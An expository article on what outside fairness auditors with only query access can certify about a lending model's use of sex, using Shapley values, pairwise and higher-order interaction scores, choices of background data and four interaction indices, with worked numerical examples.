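# What black-box auditors can certify from Shapley interaction explanations

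## The audit setting and how interaction scores are calculated

A fairness audit is an outside check on whether a machine-learning model's outputs depend on something they should not, such as a person's race or sex. In many audits, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Shapley interaction scores are one way to turn those outputs into evidence. They come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the model's input features, the payoff is one prediction, and the scores divide that prediction among single features and combinations of features. How much an auditor can establish about the role of race or sex from these scores depends heavily on how they are computed.

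### The lender and the auditor

A bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default. The bank is the developer, which owns the model, answers queries about it, and may want the model to pass the audit. The auditor is an outside party who sends the queries and must report whether the model has a stated property. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) include state regulators, consulting firms and groups of users among possible auditors. The property here is dependence on a protected attribute, a feature such as race or sex that the lending decision should not depend on.

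In the United States, the law behind that "should" is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to drop disparate impact from its enforcement of the Act. Under that doctrine, a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because of its unequal results. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026. For a US lender, the change probably shifts attention toward whether the model uses the attribute itself.

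The auditor has black-box access, meaning complete control of the inputs and full sight of the outputs. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016), an early proposal to audit models with Shapley values, takes the term from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three further kinds of access, none of which the bank's auditor has. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access lets the auditor see the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers material such as source code, documentation and training data.

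The auditor still has considerable freedom. It can submit any loan application, including ones for invented people. It can choose the background data, which are the records that supply values for features an explanation treats as absent. It also decides how many queries to make, up to any limit the bank sets. That limit can constrain the audit. *CAFÉ*, which compares how many queries several audit methods need, notes that auditors often reach a model only through an interface that caps the rate of calls or charges for each one.

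*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a loop in which the auditor picks an input, the developer returns the model's output, and the auditor either stops with a yes-or-no verdict or picks another input based on what it has learned. In this version, the developer also sends an explanation with each output. An auditor with enough queries can compute Shapley scores from the outputs alone, so it does not need the developer to supply them.

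The auditor cannot see how the outputs are produced. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor separate a model from the filters around it, so if the bank applies a hand-written rule after the model, the auditor sees only the combined result. The auditor also cannot confirm that the answers come from the deployed model, since a developer may give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Yadav and colleagues assume truthful answers in their main analysis, and interaction scores describe the model that customers face only under the same assumption.

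### Why auditors turned to combinations of features

An auditor who varies one field at a time can miss a rule that depends on two fields together. Datta and colleagues give the example of a model that selects only people who are both old and well paid. For someone young and poor, changing only age or only income does not affect the decision, though the model uses both. They found the same pattern in a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year: for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, replacing any one feature left the classification unchanged. Protected attributes can work the same way. Bartscher (2020), in *It Takes Two to Borrow*, recounts that before the 1974 Act, US mortgage lenders commonly counted only half of a wife's income, or none of it, in a couple's joint application, especially if she was of "childbearing age". Sex counted there in combination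 with marriage and age, though lenders also often refused single women credit in their own name. An audit that looks only at the average effect of sex could badly understate the effect of such a rule on young wives. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) makes the general point that a decision can appear fair on each characteristic separately but not on their interactions.

### Coalitions and hybrid inputs

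A model with ten fields needs ten values, so the auditor cannot leave one blank to learn what the model would predict without it. To treat a field as absent, the auditor must fill it with a value from somewhere else.

The usual method starts with the applicant whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition is the set of features that keep her values. The auditor replaces the value of every other feature with the value from a background record. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call the result a composite input.

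Suppose the applicant is a 34-year-old married woman with three years in her job, and the background record describes a 61-year-old single man with thirty years in his. If the coalition is age and sex, the hybrid is a 34-year-old single woman with thirty years in her job. No such person could exist, but the model still estimates her default risk, and that estimate goes into the average like any other.

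That average is the value function, the rule that gives each coalition a number:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)]

Here f is the model and x is the applicant. The term x_S stands for her values on the features in coalition S, and X_−S for a randomly drawn background record's values on the other features. E means the average over those draws. With 100 background records, the auditor builds 100 hybrids for each coalition, queries the model on all of them, and averages the outputs. When the coalition is empty, v(∅) is the model's average output on the background data, and when it contains every feature, v is the model's prediction for the applicant, f(x).

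Other ways of filling the gaps include using one fixed baseline record or drawing values that depend on those the applicant keeps. *Null importance* (2026) stresses that the meaning of "no importance" for a feature depends entirely on the choice of value function.

### From coalition values to scores

Now suppose the features join the coalition one at a time, in random order. Each arrival changes v by some amount, possibly zero. A feature's Shapley value is its average change on arrival over all possible orders. Written as a formula, with T+i meaning the coalition T with feature i added:

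φ(i) = Σ [t!(d − t − 1)!/d!] × [v(T+i) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every coalition T that does not contain i, where t is the number of features in T and d is the number of features in the model. The factorials weight each T by how often its features are exactly the ones that come before i, across all orderings of the features. The Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between the applicant's prediction and the background average. A feature that never changes v has a Shapley value of zero.

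A Shapley value has one number per feature, though, so it cannot distinguish a feature that acts alone from one that acts only in company. For that the auditor needs the pairwise difference. For two features i and j, joining a coalition S that contains neither, it is

v(S+ij) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

This is the change from adding both features at once, minus the sum of the changes from adding i alone and adding j alone. If the two separate changes add up to the joint one, the difference is zero.

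The pure effect extends the idea to sets of any size. It is the contribution of a set of features that no smaller subset accounts for, and mathematicians also call it the Möbius coefficient. One can build it from the bottom up. The pure effect of the empty set, m(∅), is the background average v(∅). The pure effect of a single feature is m(i) = v(i) − v(∅). For any larger set S, take v(S) and subtract the pure effects of all the smaller sets inside it, the empty one included. For a pair this works out to

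m(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

which is the pairwise difference when no other feature is present. For larger sets the signs keep alternating: m(S) is the sum of v(T) over all subsets T of S, with a plus sign when S and T differ by an even number of features and a minus sign when they differ by an odd number.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two facts about pure effects. First, the pure effects of all the subsets of a coalition add up to that coalition's value, so the pure effects of all sets add up to f(x). Second, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of m(S)/s over every set S that contains it, where m(S) is the pure effect of S and s is the size of S. Each feature therefore gets half of a two-feature effect and a third of a three-feature effect. The split is equal even when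 one feature is sex and the other is something the bank may lawfully use.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose the bank's model has only two inputs, sex and marital status. It predicts a 50% chance of default for married women and 10% for everyone else. The applicant is a married woman. The background data consist of four records: a single man, a married man, a single woman and a married woman. With two features there are four coalitions.

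| Features that keep the applicant's values | Inputs, in the order of the four records | Model outputs (%) | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | single man, married man, single woman, married woman | 10, 10, 10, 50 | 20 |
| Sex | single woman, married woman, single woman, married woman | 10, 50, 10, 50 | 30 |
| Marital status | married man, married man, married woman, married woman | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 30 |
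| Both | married woman, all four times | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |

Two features can be added in two orders. If sex is added first, it raises v by 10 points, from 20 to 30. If it is added second, it raises v by 20 points, from 30 to 50. The Shapley value of sex is the average of these changes, 15. The same calculation gives 15 for marital status. The two values add up to 30, which is the applicant's 50 minus the background's 20.

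The interaction is 50 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 10. The pure effects are 20 for the empty set (the background average), 10 for sex, 10 for marital status and 10 for the pair, which add up to the prediction of 50. The last three make up the 30-point gap between the prediction and the background average. Each feature's Shapley value is 15, as expected, which is the sum of its own effect of 10 and half of the pair's 10.

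Sex has a pure effect of 10 points, even though the rule never distinguishes a single woman from a single man. This is because half of the background records are married, so changing every record's sex to female raises the rule's average output. The rule adds 40 points for being a married woman, but the interaction score is only 10. In this example, the score equals the 40 points multiplied by the applicant's distance from the background on each feature. Half the records are already women and half are already married, so the score is 40 × ½ × ½. An auditor who reads the score as "the penalty for being a married woman" would understate that penalty by a factor of four.

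### Synergy and redundancy

The same applicant can get the same 50% from quite different rules. Here are three, with the same four background records.

| Rule | v(none) | v(sex) | v(marital status) | v(both) | Shapley value of each feature | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for married women, 10% for everyone else | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 15 | +10 |
| 10%, plus 20 points for women, plus 20 points for married people | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
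| 10% for single men, 50% for everyone else | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | −10 |

A positive score means synergy, where the two features together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate contributions. A negative score, as in the last row, means redundancy. Being a woman or being married is enough on its own to bring the estimate to 50%, and being both does not raise it further. This redundancy is in how the model responds, and it can occur even when the features are unrelated in the data, as sex and marital status are in these four records.

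The sign of an interaction score depends on the model's output and the applicant as well as the rule. If the bank's model returned the chance of repayment instead of default, every score in the table would change sign, and the rule that singles out married women would show a negative interaction. Under that same rule, with default as the output, a single woman's interaction score is 10 − 30 − 10 + 20 = −10. Her sex raises the estimate by 10 points, her being single lowers it by 10, and the interaction removes a penalty that never applied to her. The label "redundancy" poorly describes this, and an auditor would learn more from all four coalition values.

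The middle row is the one that gets misread in practice. The combination has no penalty of its own there, even though the married woman's 50% is well above the 30% for a single woman or a married man. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, argue that many audits of language models get this case wrong because they flag a subgroup whenever it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. They contrast this with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's description of intersectional discrimination as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which requires the combined effect to exceed the sum of the separate effects.

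To see how much the difference matters, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets with no interactions in them. The common criterion, with the usual significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset. Their method, which compares each subgroup with the sum of its separate effects and tests only the remainder, flagged an average of 0.09. In the simplest case, that remainder is the four-term difference above, but they calculate it from average answers for groups of invented personas rather than from hybrid inputs.

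### More features, and the cost in queries

With a third feature, the pairwise difference depends on which other features are present. Suppose the bank's rule returns 50% for young married women and 10% for everyone else. The background data holds eight records, one for each combination of sex, marital status and age (young or old). For a young married woman, the empty coalition has value 15, any one feature gives 20, any two give 30, and all three give 50. The difference for sex and marital status is 30 − 20 − 20 + 15 = 5 when age is outside the coalition and 50 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 10 when age is inside. Both numbers are correct, and interaction indices differ partly in how they combine them.

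In this case, each single feature, each pair and the group of all three has a pure effect of 5 points. These seven effects add up to the 35 points between the background average and the applicant's prediction. Each feature's Shapley value is about 11.7 points, of which only 5 come from the feature by itself.

Every added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, and with 100 background records a full calculation could take around 100,000 queries for a single applicant. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions, and uses each sampled value to update every score at once. Sampling can still take many queries. In the comparison in *CAFÉ* (2025), KernelSHAP, a popular sampling method for Shapley values, would take about 2.5 million queries to cover 240 test cases, or roughly 10,000 per case.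 An auditor who cares about one pair of features can use far fewer, since a single pairwise difference needs only four coalition values, or at most 400 queries with 100 background records. Merrick and Taly warn that small samples of background records add considerable uncertainty to the scores, and recommend reporting confidence intervals.

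## Stating exactly what is to be certified

"The model does not depend on sex" can mean at least six things, and a model can satisfy some of them while violating others. An auditor who does not pick one before querying the model may report a different claim from the one they proved.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the meanings. A null importance defines exactly what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, much as a null hypothesis defines what it means for an effect to be absent. According to the paper, fairness criteria differ mainly in the sense in which they require the protected attribute to be irrelevant.

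### Six claims about one small model

Suppose the bank's model has three inputs: sex, whether the applicant took maternity leave in the past year, and income in five bands. It estimates a 30% chance of default for women in the lowest income band who took maternity leave, and 10% for everyone else.

These inputs allow 20 possible applications, which form ten flip pairs. The two applications in a flip pair differ only in the protected attribute, and the pair is responsive if their outputs differ. In the only responsive pair, a lowest-band applicant with maternity leave gets 30% as a woman and 10% as a man.

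The bank also has records of 1,000 real applicants, half of them women. Ten of the women took maternity leave and are in the lowest band. No man's record shows maternity leave. In the table, f is the model and x is an applicant's values for every feature except sex.

| Claim | Exact form | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere | f(woman, x) = f(man, x) for every x | No |
| No change on realistic inputs | The same, for every x that occurs with both sexes | Yes |
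| Change in at most a share ε of pairs | P(a flip pair is responsive) ≤ ε | Depends on ε and on how the auditor draws pairs |
| Output independent of sex | Women and men have the same distribution of outputs | No |
| Output independent of sex, given the other features | Women and men with the same x have the same distribution of outputs | Yes |
| No causal effect | Setting everyone's sex to "woman" or to "man" gives the same distribution of outputs | No |

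Raskutti and colleagues call "no change anywhere" the global functional null. It depends only on the function, not on the mix of applicants. They also define local versions, which cover only inputs near a given person. For a yes-or-no attribute such as sex, the natural local claim is that flipping it leaves this applicant's output unchanged. That claim is true of 18 of the 20 possible applications, so an auditor who explains a few typical applicants could easily miss the two where it fails.

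The "yes" for realistic inputs is uncomfortable because the model plainly penalizes some women. The claim holds because no man has taken maternity leave, so the bank has no realistic man to compare them with. If the auditor requires only one member of each pair to be realistic, the ten women count and the claim fails. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) similarly warns that testing loan software only on a bank's actual customers can hide discrimination that appears across all possible applications.

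The share also depends on how the auditor draws pairs. If all ten flip pairs are equally likely, 10% of them are responsive. If the auditor draws a real applicant and flips the applicant's sex, the share is ten in 1,000, or 1%. With ε set at 5%, the model fails under the first method and passes under the second.

Demographic parity requires the output to be independent of sex. The model violates it slightly, since its average estimate is 10.4% for women and 10% for men. A twin model that ignores sex and gives 30% to anyone in the lowest band who took maternity leave has the same averages, even though it satisfies "no change anywhere". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) notes more generally that a predictor can use only permitted features and still violate demographic parity if the protected attribute influences those features.

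Independence given the other features holds for the same reason as "no change on realistic inputs". For a model with categorical inputs and no randomness, the two claims are equivalent, since both mean that applicants who differ only in sex get the same output, wherever such applicants occur. Raskutti and colleagues show that further conditions are needed to conclude from this independence that the function itself does not depend on the feature. One is that the other features do not determine that feature, which fails here because maternity leave determines sex. Independence given the other features also differs from equalized odds, a fairness criterion that compares women and men with the same true outcome, such as having repaid the loan.

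A bank might instead argue that the model would predict just as well without the sex field. Raskutti and colleagues call this the risk-based null. It is true here, since the twin gives every real applicant the same estimate, but it concerns the best model the bank could have built without that field, and the model in use still has the penalty.

### Two meanings of "no causal effect"

An auditor can change only the sex field on an application and see whether the output changes. This is an experiment on the software, and Galhotra and colleagues call the share of inputs for which the output changes the causal discrimination score. The causal claim in the table is about sex itself, including everything that sex influences. If every applicant had been a man, nobody would have taken maternity leave and every estimate would be 10%, whereas some estimates would be 30% if every applicant had been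 a woman. The claim therefore fails for both the bank's model and the twin, even though the twin has no responsive pairs.

This population-level claim does not seem to guarantee counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different, though Raskutti and colleagues equate the two. Take a model that estimates 30% for married women and single men, and 10% for single women and married men. Suppose half of each sex is married and sex has no influence on who marries. The distribution of estimates is then the same whether everyone's sex is set to "woman" or to "man", with half the people at 30% and half at 10%, but each person's estimate differs between the two settings.

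Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, extends the point with a score that measures how far each person is from their own group's average. In lending, the score might compare a woman's income with other women's and a man's with other men's. This score can have exactly the same distribution in both groups. But whether a particular woman's score would be the same if she were a man depends on how her actual income relates to the income she would have had as a man. Nobody ever observes both incomes, so some differences that matter for counterfactual fairness can't be detected by any experiment.

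An auditor cannot answer the causal question from records alone either. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) constructs two scenarios with the same joint distribution of loan outcomes, protected attribute and scores. In one, the score adds the protected attribute to other information about the applicant. In the other, the score is a single feature, such as wealth, that is correlated with the attribute and directly predicts repayment. Any test that uses only these three variables must give the same result in both scenarios.

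An auditor who makes causal assumptions can conclude more. Raskutti and colleagues show that if sex were assigned as if at random, the population-level causal claim would be equivalent to independence of the output from sex. That assumption may be reasonable for births, but it is less safe for a bank's applicants, because sex may affect who applies. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions with no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, unequal group outcomes count against counterfactual fairness, but equal outcomes do not establish it.

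### Which properties queries can settle

Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give identical outputs on every input must receive the same verdict. Suppose a former customer asks the bank to delete her data, and the auditor wants to know whether the bank removed her record before training. Models trained with and without that record could have identical outputs, so the auditor cannot determine this from queries. Dependence on sex is testable, because if two models always agree, they have the same responsive flip pairs and therefore the same share of them.

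The definition depends on the set of inputs considered. The bank's model and its twin agree on all 15 applications that could realistically occur and differ only on a lowest-band man with maternity leave. An auditor with unrestricted queries can distinguish the models by submitting that application. If the bank's interface rejects it as invalid, the auditor cannot tell them apart and so cannot test for "no change anywhere".

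An auditor can test a model for demographic parity from its outputs once the population is fixed, because two models with identical outputs will show the same gap between women and men in any given population. But queries don't reveal who is in that population, so the auditor also needs records that include sex.

### The gap between zero and ε

To say what a successful audit would be, Yadav and colleagues give every model a score s between 0 and 1. For dependence on sex, s is the share of flip pairs that are responsive. An (ε, δ)-auditor is a procedure that meets two conditions:

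- If s is greater than ε, it answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If s is exactly 0, it always answers "no".

"Yes" means the model is sensitive to sex, which counts against the bank. The number δ is the chance that the procedure misses a model with s above ε. It is not the chance that this bank's model is insensitive to sex, which would also depend on how common such models are.

Neither condition covers a score above 0 but no higher than ε, because a "no" must be certain when s is 0. Suppose the auditor has tried 1,000 pairs and found no difference. A model that never responds to sex would produce those answers, so the auditor has to say "no". A model that responds only on an untried pair would produce the same answers and so also get a "no". If one pair in a million is responsive, 1,000 random pairs will include no responsive pair about 99.9% of the time. A larger budget lets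 the auditor choose a smaller ε, but with any budget, some models will respond on an even smaller share of pairs.

The same problem arises in property testing, the study of how to check a large object by inspecting a small part of it. Montanaro and de Wolf (2013), in *A Survey of Quantum Property Testing*, explain that testers are efficient because they only have to separate objects that have a property from objects that are far from having it. Deciding borderline cases typically requires reading all or most of the object. This is easy for the small lending model, where 20 queries cover every application. But if a field such as exact income can take any value, there are infinitely many pairs to check.

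Knowing the model's structure can also close the gap. A linear classifier decides by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff. Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough to audit such a classifier if the developer also returns a truthful counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. The step from the original input to the counterfactual is parallel to the model's weight vector, so if the step leaves sex unchanged, the weight on sex is zero. This result holds for every ε, including zero. However, the auditor has to know that the model is linear, and a finite set of black-box queries cannot establish that.

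A threshold is also necessary for logged decisions. An auditor without query access who wants to test whether decisions are independent of sex given the other features needs applicants of both sexes who match on all those features. When the features are categorical, such matches occur, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that a valid test is possible. When they include exact incomes, almost no two applicants match. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, without further restrictions on the data, a test whose false-alarm rate never exceeds a set level detects real dependence no more often than that level.

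*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) relaxed the requirement so that the test has to control false alarms only as the sample grows. Every such test still has almost no power against some form of dependence, but Sutherland constructed one that detects, with probability tending to one, any dependence above a chosen threshold. Query access avoids much of this difficulty because the auditor can create the missing match.

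### Three kinds of finding

A responsive flip pair proves that the model depends on sex for at least some inputs. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018), which studies how to check whether a function depends on only a few of its variables, relies on the fact that a variable is relevant exactly when such a pair exists. The proof needs no background data and has no margin of error, and anyone with the same access can repeat it. It assumes that the bank answers truthfully and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. If outputs vary at random, one difference may be noise, so the auditor has to repeat the queries and compare distributions. A single pair also doesn't refute demographic parity, because differences in opposite directions can cancel across a population.

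A statistical bound is a number with a stated chance of error. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) divides black-box audits into those that check whether a property exceeds a threshold and those that estimate its size. The (ε, δ)-auditor checks a threshold. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) estimates how much better a model ranks people in one group than in another, and requires the estimate to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires query access and each person's group and true outcome. Here ε is a margin of error, while for Yadav and colleagues it is the share of responsive pairs below which the auditor guarantees nothing. An audit report that gives only "ε = 0.05" is therefore ambiguous. A bound also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled, which is why 10% and 1% can both be correct for the same model.

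An indication is evidence that supports a claim but does not guarantee it. An interaction score of zero is often only an indication that a feature has no effect, because effects can cancel in the average. The same result can be a bound for one claim and an indication for another. With enough records, the gap between 10.4% and 10% supports a statistical bound on the difference between women and men. But it is only an indication that the model uses the sex field, since the twin produces the same gap without using sex.

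The table sets out what each claim requires, assuming truthful answers and a model without randomness.

| Claim | Access and data needed | What can refute it | What can support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change anywhere | Queries on any input, including impossible people | Proof by example | A bound on the share of responsive pairs, or proof if the auditor tries every pair |
| No change on realistic inputs | Queries, plus records or rules showing which inputs are realistic | Proof by example, with both inputs realistic | The same, over realistic pairs |
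| Change in at most a share ε of pairs | Queries, plus a stated rule for drawing pairs | Statistical bound | Statistical bound |
| Output independent of sex | Outputs for real records that include sex | Statistical bound | A bound on the size of the gap |
| Output independent of sex, given the other features | Queries, plus records showing which combinations occur with both sexes; or a log with enough matching applicants | Proof by example with queries; statistical bound from a log | A bound on the remaining dependence |
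| No causal effect | Outputs for real records that include sex, plus a causal model of how sex affects the other features | A bound if the causal model is right; otherwise an indication | A bound on the effect if the causal model is right; otherwise an indication |

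## Choosing the background data and the interaction index

Two auditors can query the same model about the same applicant, make no mistakes, and still get interaction scores with opposite signs. In the framework that Fumagalli and colleagues built around pure effects, four questions settle the calculation:

- Does the explanation cover one prediction or the model's general behavior?
- Does it score single features, groups or interactions?
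- How does it fill in absent features?
- How much do the effects of larger sets count toward the scores of smaller ones?

An auditor who wants interaction scores for one loan applicant has answered the first two questions. The auditor answers the third by choosing a replacement rule and the fourth by choosing an interaction index.

### Three rules for replacing absent features

In the formulas below, b is one fixed record, X is a randomly drawn background record, and x is the applicant.

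| Rule | v(S) | Question it answers | Does it query unrealistic inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | f(x_S, b_−S) | Which features account for the difference between this applicant's prediction and the reference person's? | Yes, if some mixtures of the two records are impossible |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_−S)] | What is the average output if everyone in the background takes the applicant's values on S? | Yes, often |
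| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | What output should one expect for a person known to share the applicant's values on S? | No, if the average covers only real records |

The marginal rule is the one used in the earlier examples. Explanation software often calls it "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

A single baseline is the cheapest option, at one query per coalition. The difficulty is in choosing the record. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison of Shapley methods, notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and a loan application certainly has no neutral value for sex. Take again the rule that gives married women a 50% chance of default and everyone else 10%. For a married woman, each possible baseline gives a different result, in percentage points:

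| Baseline record | Shapley value of sex | Shapley value of marital status | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single man | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Married man | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Single woman | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Married woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 15 | 15 | 10 |

All of these rows are correct. In a similar case, a new baseline moves all the credit to one of two features, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two attributions as disagreeing without either being wrong.

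The last row matches the marginal scores for the same four records because *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) defines the marginal version as the expected single-baseline score when the baseline is a random record. The interaction of 10 comes entirely from the one record that differs from the applicant on both features.

Background records that share the applicant's sex contribute nothing to the score for sex. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this when a bank explains a refusal. If the baseline matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, the explanation credits only things she can change, such as getting a high school diploma. This may help her, but an audit using that baseline could not detect reliance on sex, because sex would score zero however heavily the model relied on it.

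The marginal and conditional rules differ when features are related in the data. Suppose the background has ten records: four married women, one single woman, one married man and four single men. The model and the applicant are the same as before.

| Rule | v(none) | v(sex) | v(marital status) | v(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 26 | 30 | 30 | 50 | +16 |
| Conditional | 26 | 42 | 42 | 50 | −8 |

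Under the marginal rule, the auditor changes all ten records to "woman" and leaves their marital statuses alone. Half of them are then married women, so the average is 30. Under the conditional rule, the auditor uses only the five actual women, four of whom are married, and gets an average of 42. A woman in these records is likely to be married, so learning her marital status adds little. The marginal interaction score describes synergy in the model, while the conditional one mixes that synergy with redundancy in the data. The Shapley values don't reveal the disagreement, since both rules give 12 points to each feature.

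Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the conditional and marginal rules coincide if the features are independent. They also prove that, for a linear model, the marginal rule coincides with a single baseline set to the average of every feature. In a lending model, however, that baseline would have a value for sex between those for male and female.

The conditional rule is also hard to estimate. An auditor who wants the average output for people with the applicant's exact income may find that the applicant is the only one. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if none of her values occurs in any other record, every coalition except the empty one matches only her record, and all features get equal Shapley values whatever the model does. The interaction scores are also uninformative, because each pair's pure effect equals the average output minus her prediction, so every pair looks redundant.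 Averaging over people with similar values helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores changed with the amount of smoothing, and they had no clear way to choose it.

The marginal rule or a set of single baselines is better for a claim about whether the model uses the sex field. If the model ignores that field, changing it never alters v under either rule, whereas conditional scores can be nonzero for an attribute that the model never uses. The drawback is that some inputs are unrealistic. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the marginal rule breaks the links between features and so queries the model in regions with little or no data. Those queries are valid evidence about whether the field changes the output anywhere, but an auditor who wants to certify only realistic inputs has to discard them or use another method.

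The conditional rule suits questions about outcomes. In the example, v(sex) − v(none) is 16 points, which is how much higher women's average estimate is than the average for all ten people. Raskutti and colleagues also list a causal rule, where v(S) is the expected output if an intervention gave people the applicant's values on S. This rule comes closest to the claim of no causal effect, and it needs the same causal model.

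### Four indices for sharing out larger effects

The order of an explanation is the size of the largest feature set that gets a score. An auditor who reports only single features and pairs is giving a second-order explanation and must decide what to do with effects that involve three or more features. The four common indices treat these larger effects differently.

The Shapley interaction index averages the pairwise difference over all coalitions T that contain neither feature:

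I(ij) = Σ [t!(d − t − 2)!/(d − 1)!] × [v(T+ij) − v(T+i) − v(T+j) + v(T)]

Here t is the size of T and d is the number of features. One can picture treating i and j as one combined feature, shuffling it among the others, and taking the difference at the set of features that comes before it. The single-feature scores are ordinary Shapley values.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) starts from the same pair scores and corrects the single-feature scores to avoid double counting. For n = 2, the n-Shapley value of each pair is I(ij), and that of each feature is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. The n-Shapley values are the plain Shapley values when n = 1 and the pure effects when n equals the number of features.

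*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives each single feature only its pure effect. For a pair of features i and j, it puts all features in random order without merging any, and averages the pairwise difference at the set of features that come before both.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, treat the problem as curve fitting. They choose single and pair scores so that the sum of the scores within each coalition is as close as possible to that coalition's value. They require an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions and minimize a weighted sum of squared errors over the rest.

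All four indices satisfy three axioms. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any set containing a feature that never changes v. A fourth axiom, efficiency, requires all the scores up to the chosen order to add up to f(x) − v(∅). For single features, these four axioms leave only the Shapley value. For interactions they leave many possibilities, so each index needs something more:

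- The Shapley interaction index gives up efficiency. Instead it satisfies a recursive axiom: the score for i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its Shapley value when j is always absent.
- The n-Shapley values restore efficiency by construction.
- Shapley-Taylor adds an interaction distribution axiom, under which a pure effect of a large set gives nothing to subsets below the top order.
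- Faith-Shap adds the requirement of a best fit.

### A pure three-way effect of 0.6

Suppose the model estimates a default risk of 0.7 for young married women and 0.1 for everyone else. The applicant is a young married woman, and the baseline is an old single man. Every coalition has the value 0.1 except the full one, which has 0.7. Apart from the baseline output of 0.1, the only pure effect is therefore the 0.6 for all three features together.

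For sex and marital status, the pairwise difference is 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0 when age is absent, and 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 when age is present. The Shapley interaction index gives the two cases equal weight, so the pair scores 0.3. Shapley-Taylor averages over random orders of the features, and age comes before both other features in a third of them, so the pair scores 0.2. The other pairs get the same scores by symmetry.

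| Index, second order | Each pair | Each single feature | Sum of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

The scores from each of the three efficient indices add up to 0.6, as they should, but those from the Shapley interaction index do not. Its pair scores alone add up to more than the whole effect, and Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this inflation grows with the number of features. For a pure effect of ten features, the pair scores add up to five times the effect.

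An auditor who reported the −0.1 as "sex lowers this applicant's risk by 10 points" would be wrong, since no woman gets a lower estimate from this model than a man with the same age and marital status. The negative score comes from how the indices are calculated. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.2 and belongs to two pairs, so its n-Shapley value is 0.2 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.1. Faith-Shap also gives −0.1, because that produces a better fit. With pairs at 0.3 and single features at −0.1, the fitted value is off by 0.1 for every one-feature and two-feature coalition. With the Shapley-Taylor scores, it is exact for one feature but off by 0.2 for two, so the total squared error is twice as large.

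Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values start to differ when four features act together. For a pure four-way effect of 0.6, n-Shapley gives each pair 0.2 and each single feature −0.15, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.18 and each single feature −0.12. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 0.1.

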